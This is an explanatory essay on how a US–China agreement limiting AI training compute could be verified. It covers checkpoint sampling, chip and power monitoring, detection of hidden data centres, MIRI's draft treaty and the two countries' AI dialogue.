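Repeating an entire training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors have to sample. Suppose they check a random 5% of the intervals between checkpoints, and cheating occupies 20 intervals. Each of the 20 has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.95^20, or 36%. The inspectors therefore have a 64% chance of catching at least one. Small changes in the assumptions matter a lot:

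| Share of intervals checked | False intervals | Chance that repeating a false interval exposes it | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 100% | 64% |
| 5% | 5 | 100% | 23% |
| 11% | 20 | 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 20 | 50% | 40% |

Whether 64% is enough to deter cheating depends on what the cheat stands to gain. In the invented example used for Coe and Vaynman's arms control model, it would deter a cheat who stood to gain 60 but not one who stood to gain 80.

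The table's last row is the most realistic, because the tests can fail. Researchers have already forged training histories that passed earlier checks of this kind, and Shavit leaves designing a reliable one as an open problem. A government might be willing to spend twice the cost of a training run on forging its history. Inspectors have one advantage, since the owner must submit the history without knowing which tests they will use.

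They could also make the owner register its data and settings before training begins. But it isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, because the model generates some of the data during training. Developers use reinforcement learning much more now than they did in 2023.

### Checks outside the chip

Shavit's scheme relies on chips to log their own activity accurately. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Their study is a RAND working paper that hadn't yet been peer-reviewed, but they interviewed 18 experts for it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting computations. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of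 chips. China would also have to trust chips that an American company designed.

Baker and colleagues therefore add off-chip equipment that both countries can examine. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Sensors would measure power use, from which inspectors could estimate a site's total computing. If the declared jobs accounted for less than that total, the site must have done undeclared work.

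The lower the limit on training compute, the more precise the sensors have to be. At a site with 100,000 H100s, sensors that can be wrong by 5% could miss the work of 5,000 chips. At 10^15 useful operations a second each, an optimistic speed, those chips would need almost eight months for a run of 10^26 FLOP but little more than two days for a run of 10^24. The sensors would therefore be useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP but nearly useless for enforcing one of 10^24.

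Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work to the chips' own security features, the taps and the sensors, making six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement alone, so a country would have to defeat all six to be safe from detection. The layers cover training and also the use of finished models, which Shavit's scheme mostly leaves out.

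### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

The most detailed public assessment of ways to find hidden chips comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They rate each method by the size of the cluster it could find, and set a target date for having every cluster of that size under monitoring:

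| H100s in the cluster | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | Target after the agreement starts | Methods rated very useful to foreign inspectors, besides declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Sales records, inspections, satellites, power monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same, plus monitoring of the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, black market, whistleblowers |
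| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, black market, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers |

For all but the largest clusters, the target date is close to the time a hidden cluster would need to break the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the schedule leaves almost no room for delay. The dates and ratings are judgements by people who support the treaty, not results based on measured detection rates. No government appears to have published a test in which one team hid a cluster and another tried to find it.

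Satellites are good at detecting large computing sites. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites of about this size from their buildings, substations and heat. A government could bury the power lines, but satellites would detect the digging. It could also hide chips in an aluminium smelter, where heavy power use is normal, so inspectors might have to visit every smelter. Inspectors still have to enter a building to learn whether it holds a secret training run or an ordinary cloud business, because heat and power use don't distinguish the two.

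Inspectors could find smaller sites by counting chips as they leave the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow new chips from these plants to their owners. Older chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, which also has a growing chip industry.

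If China gathered even the low end of that estimate, 100,000 H100s, in one place, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at the speed assumed in the table. In Shavit's scenario of 10 million chips, a directory that was 99% complete would still miss 100,000 of them.

People may reveal what satellites and sales records can't, particularly about work inside military bases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any month. The monthly chance of exposure is then 39% if 500 people know and 5% if 50 do. The chance per person could be far lower in a country that punishes informers harshly. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, ran for 15 years before its decisive defection, which suggests this.

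Several weak detection methods may together be enough to deter cheating. In the repeated game, a monthly detection chance of about 11% made cheating unattractive at a discount factor of 0.9. If satellites had a 5% chance of exposing a site each month, whistleblowers 4% and sales records 3%, the combined chance would be 11.5%. This figure assumes that the methods fail independently, but a small site in a guarded base with smuggled chips might evade all three. Detection could also come too late. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, and at these detection rates it would have a 61% chance of remaining undetected until then.

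### A draft treaty

MIRI's draft agreement combines most of these methods. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and developers may not use more than 10^23 FLOP to improve a model that existed before the treaty. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

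| Question | The draft's answer |
|---|---|
| What does a country reveal? | A register of its chips, and the code, data and expected compute for runs that need approval |
| To whom? | A joint technical body, which passes everything it receives to the United States and China |
| How soon? | The register within 120 days and then every 90 days; training runs before they start |
| Who checks? | Inspectors from both countries, the technical body and both countries' intelligence services |
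| What does a false report cost? | Extra monitoring, loss of chips or sanctions; as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

The draft also bans research into better training algorithms and more efficient AI chips. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to train a 10^24 FLOP model today. Without the ban, if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 81 days two years from now. But a research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them, but they concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

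Violations are easier to recognise under a near-total ban than under an agreement to slow down. Under a ban, any large training run that inspectors find is a violation unless the technical body has granted an exemption. Under a slowdown, inspectors would have to work out how capable each new model was, which requires much deeper access.

The draft's procedure for inspecting suspicious sites is weak because the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. A country must open a site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, but that decision needs the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first consists of those two countries. The idea of such inspections comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule would be better, though it can't work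 in a council of two.

The United States could treat a Chinese veto as a sign of guilt, just as nuclear inspectors, according to Baker and colleagues, can presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate. But that presumption can be badly wrong, as it was with Iraq, which obstructed inspectors before 2003 but turned out to have no active nuclear weapons program.

The draft also allows at most 20 of these inspections in each country per year. If American intelligence had a list of 200 suspicious buildings in China and one contained a secret cluster, a year of random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it. The inspections are useful only if intelligence agencies can first narrow the list to a few dozen.

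Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA, with hardware that reports its compute use directly to the agency as well as to a domestic body. The agency could lower the compute limit as algorithms improved. Direct reporting would require fewer visits, but it brings back the problem of trusting the chips.

### What inspectors could steal

All of these designs face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting cheating and exposing secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that one country could also hide a backdoor in equipment that the two build together.

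Shavit proposes keeping the secrets away from the inspectors. A country could remove the storage from its servers and send the chips to a neutral site, so that no foreigner entered its data centres. At first, it would hand over only hashes of its training history. The full history would go into a small, isolated cluster that both countries trusted, which would rerun the sampled intervals of training and report whether they passed.

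If the cluster can send out only a "yes" or "no", it can't leak a model's weights, which might take up terabytes. Like the missile sensor at the factory gate, such a cluster would largely resolve the trade-off. But both countries have to believe the cluster is secure, and each has spent years learning how to break into the other's computers.

MIRI's draft gives inspectors much more access. Before approving a run, they can see all its code and data under supervision, and the technical body must share what it learns with both governments. The draft permits only approved methods in these runs, so inspectors shouldn't find new techniques worth stealing. Older frontier models would be more exposed, because companies would still run them in data centres that foreign inspectors monitor.

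The chip register creates a different danger, since it would give each country a list of the other's most important data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so this needn't prevent an agreement. But MIRI's draft would gather chips in known places partly to make them easier to disable, and a government that feared a surprise attack might therefore keep some chips off the list.

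### Which methods are ready

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, sales records, interviews, intelligence | In use for other purposes; no published test against a hidden AI site |
| Cameras, seals and regular inspections | Routine at nuclear sites, where the IAEA has over 1,400 cameras |
| Whistleblower programmes | Available now; protection for people in a rival state is unproven |
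| Detecting training from power measurements | Research prototypes |
| Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run a test without revealing the data | On sale, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic; probably not secure against a determined state |
| Signed records of what a chip has done | A limited version exists |
| Repeating samples of a training run | Published methods, some of which researchers have fooled |
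| Random snapshots, network taps for verification, jointly trusted clusters | Proposals |
| Chips that refuse to run forbidden work | A proposal with major unsolved security problems |
| A worldwide chip directory and an inspection agency | Proposals |

The entries for chips and taps reflect what Baker and colleagues found in mid-2025, and engineers may have built better prototypes since. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand a cautious state would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could modify existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

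An agreement that started next year would depend mostly on human sources, satellites and inspectors in data centres. Inspectors could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would let a site serve customers but not train a large model. Reinforcement learning may weaken this distinction, because much of its compute goes into running the model.

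### The US–China dialogue

The two governments are far from negotiating anything like MIRI's treaty. They began discussing AI only recently, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first put AI on a summit agenda in 2023, and officials held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two leaders agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement didn't restrict the training of AI models.

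On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). As far as is publicly known, the two governments haven't agreed to limit training, exchange lists of data centres or admit inspectors.

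If an AI agent attacked a power company in one country, officials there could still use the incident channel before assuming the worst, to ask the other government whether it knew what had happened. MIRI's plan for building up to a treaty includes a similar channel at an early stage, along with advance notice of major training runs and yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems. Advance notice would be the natural next step because it requires no inspectors and would give each government a claim to compare with its own intelligence.

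Bucknall and colleagues think verification research is one of the safer subjects for the United States and China to work on together. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. American and Chinese engineers could try to build a network tap that both sides trusted, and test it on an old model that contains no secrets.

Waiting to reach an agreement would make detection harder. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, but in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet. If either country builds one before an agreement, inspectors will have to find a finished site whose construction nobody was watching for.
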